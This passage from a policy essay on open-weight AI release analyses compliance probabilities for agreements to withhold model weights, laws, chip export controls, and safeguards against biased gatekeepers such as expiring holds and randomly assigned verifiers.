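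| Chance that each developer complies | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, the developers' decisions are not independent. Developers who trust each other may all hold back, and those who expect someone else to publish may all stop holding back. If the ten always acted together, the chance that none published would be 95%. A longer period lowers the chance. If the figures describe a single year and the odds are the same the next year, the chance that none publishes falls from 60% over one year to 36% over two.

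The developers in this calculation are those who have the weights, so an absolutist's refusal matters more when that person has access to them. The Free Software Foundation could reject the agreement without making a release much more likely, but an absolutist engineer at one of the ten companies could wreck it by releasing the weights. A negotiator can therefore leave out some absolutist organizations, but should take care that the people with access to the weights think the terms are fair.

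A capable foreign developer is much harder to leave out of an agreement. Suppose nine American developers each have a 99% chance of keeping to the agreement and not publishing, and one Chinese developer outside it has a 30% chance of holding back for its own reasons. The chance that none of the nine publishes is 91%, but the chance that none of the ten does is 27%. Making the Americans perfectly reliable would raise that only to 30%.

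Governments could reduce the number of separate release decisions if each controlled its own developers. If two governments could each do this with 95% reliability, the chance of no release would be about 90%. Webster argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and so must have judged the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts fear of dissidents will change its mind but thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they endanger China too.

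An agreement that eventually fails can still be worth having. If the signatories are six months ahead of everyone else, withholding their weights gives defenders about six months to prepare. A head start has already helped defenders find software flaws, though it would help much less against a new biological virus. Developers also give up less under a short delay than under an indefinite hold, so each should be more likely to comply.

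### Negotiation, law and controls on chips

A law can bind developers who would never sign an agreement, and it can reach the companies that host models. MacCarthy argues that banning a model that failed its tests would have some effect, because most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to download it or a cloud company to run it. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which supports MacCarthy's argument.

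MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users, but supporters of restrictions worry most about other people, who could share files privately and rent computers in another country. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) similarly argues that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but does little against anyone who can train or steal a model. MacCarthy wants to deal with foreign developers by making safety tests a condition of selling in the United States, which would also give Washington something to bargain with in talks with China.

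Governments can also punish misconduct without restricting publication. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Washington threatened sanctions in July over fraudulent access to closed models and smuggled chips, not over open weights themselves. An advocate of open weights can support a law against fraud without giving up a sacred value.

Controls on chips need even less consent. Mishcon de Reya points out that chips are scarce and traceable, while anyone can easily copy software. Chip controls can slow the training of future models abroad, but they don't affect weights that already exist or restrict a domestic developer with plenty of chips. They also hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones, and smugglers get around them. Mishcon de Reya therefore goes too far in concluding that regulating computing power is the only realistic option.

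Advocates who refuse to endorse restrictions might still tolerate an export rule on chips, since nobody would be asking for their endorsement. Those who fear concentrated power would object, because the rule protects whoever already has the chips. Chip controls are most useful against developers whom neither an agreement nor a law can reach. Negotiation works best with the domestic developers, hosts and engineers whose cooperation a law would need anyway.

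### Answering the fear of gatekeepers

Many advocates would accept that some model might be too dangerous to publish, but they trust nobody to decide which. They expect any gatekeeper to favour large companies, punish critics or keep finding new dangers. The American government has done little to reassure them. In October Conner listed basic questions about its review framework that were still unanswered, including which models it covered and who had access to it. MacCarthy, who supports government review, calls the framework voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse could face export controls.

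Companies that help write the rules raise the same suspicion. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic with proposing an enforceable test but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. He expects the important choices to be in details such as the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof.

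An outside judge is nevertheless one of the best answers to the advocates' fear, because an official would have to show evidence to somebody independent. But this safeguard also protects dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that other safety advocates were also angry and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

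A short hold that expires automatically might satisfy more people on both sides. A regulator could stop a release for 30 days on its own authority, and the hold would then end unless a judge extended it. Supporters of restrictions would get a quick way to stop a release before the weights are out, when speed matters most. Advocates of open weights would know that official delay could not keep a model closed forever. The developer should also be able to appeal during the 30 days, and the government should pay its legal costs if it wins, because otherwise only rich companies would appeal.

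The law itself could also expire. If the whole system ended after three years unless legislators renewed it, supporters would have to show that it had found real dangers. A hold on a particular model could also end once an equally dangerous model was public, since the hold would then prevent little harm. But that rule would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Petropoulos and colleagues have a similar objection to OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models.

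Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot. The regulator could announce in advance which abilities count, how much help a model must give an attacker, and how a developer that fails can pass on a second attempt. It couldn't publish every test question, because some would be dangerous and developers could train their models to pass. Advocates might accept some secrecy if a few people they chose could see the questions. Mishcon de Reya thinks that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone, and open source developers are an obvious group to include.

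Dividing the testing among several competing verifiers would also address the worry about a single gatekeeper. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act for moving towards a market of independent verifiers. But developers could shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent this, a regulator could assign verifiers at random and charge all developers the same fee.

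These safeguards should matter most to advocates who fear concentrated power, because they reduce that power. They do little for someone who thinks no official, however fair, has the right to stop people from publishing software. That person might still dislike an expiring rule less than a permanent one.
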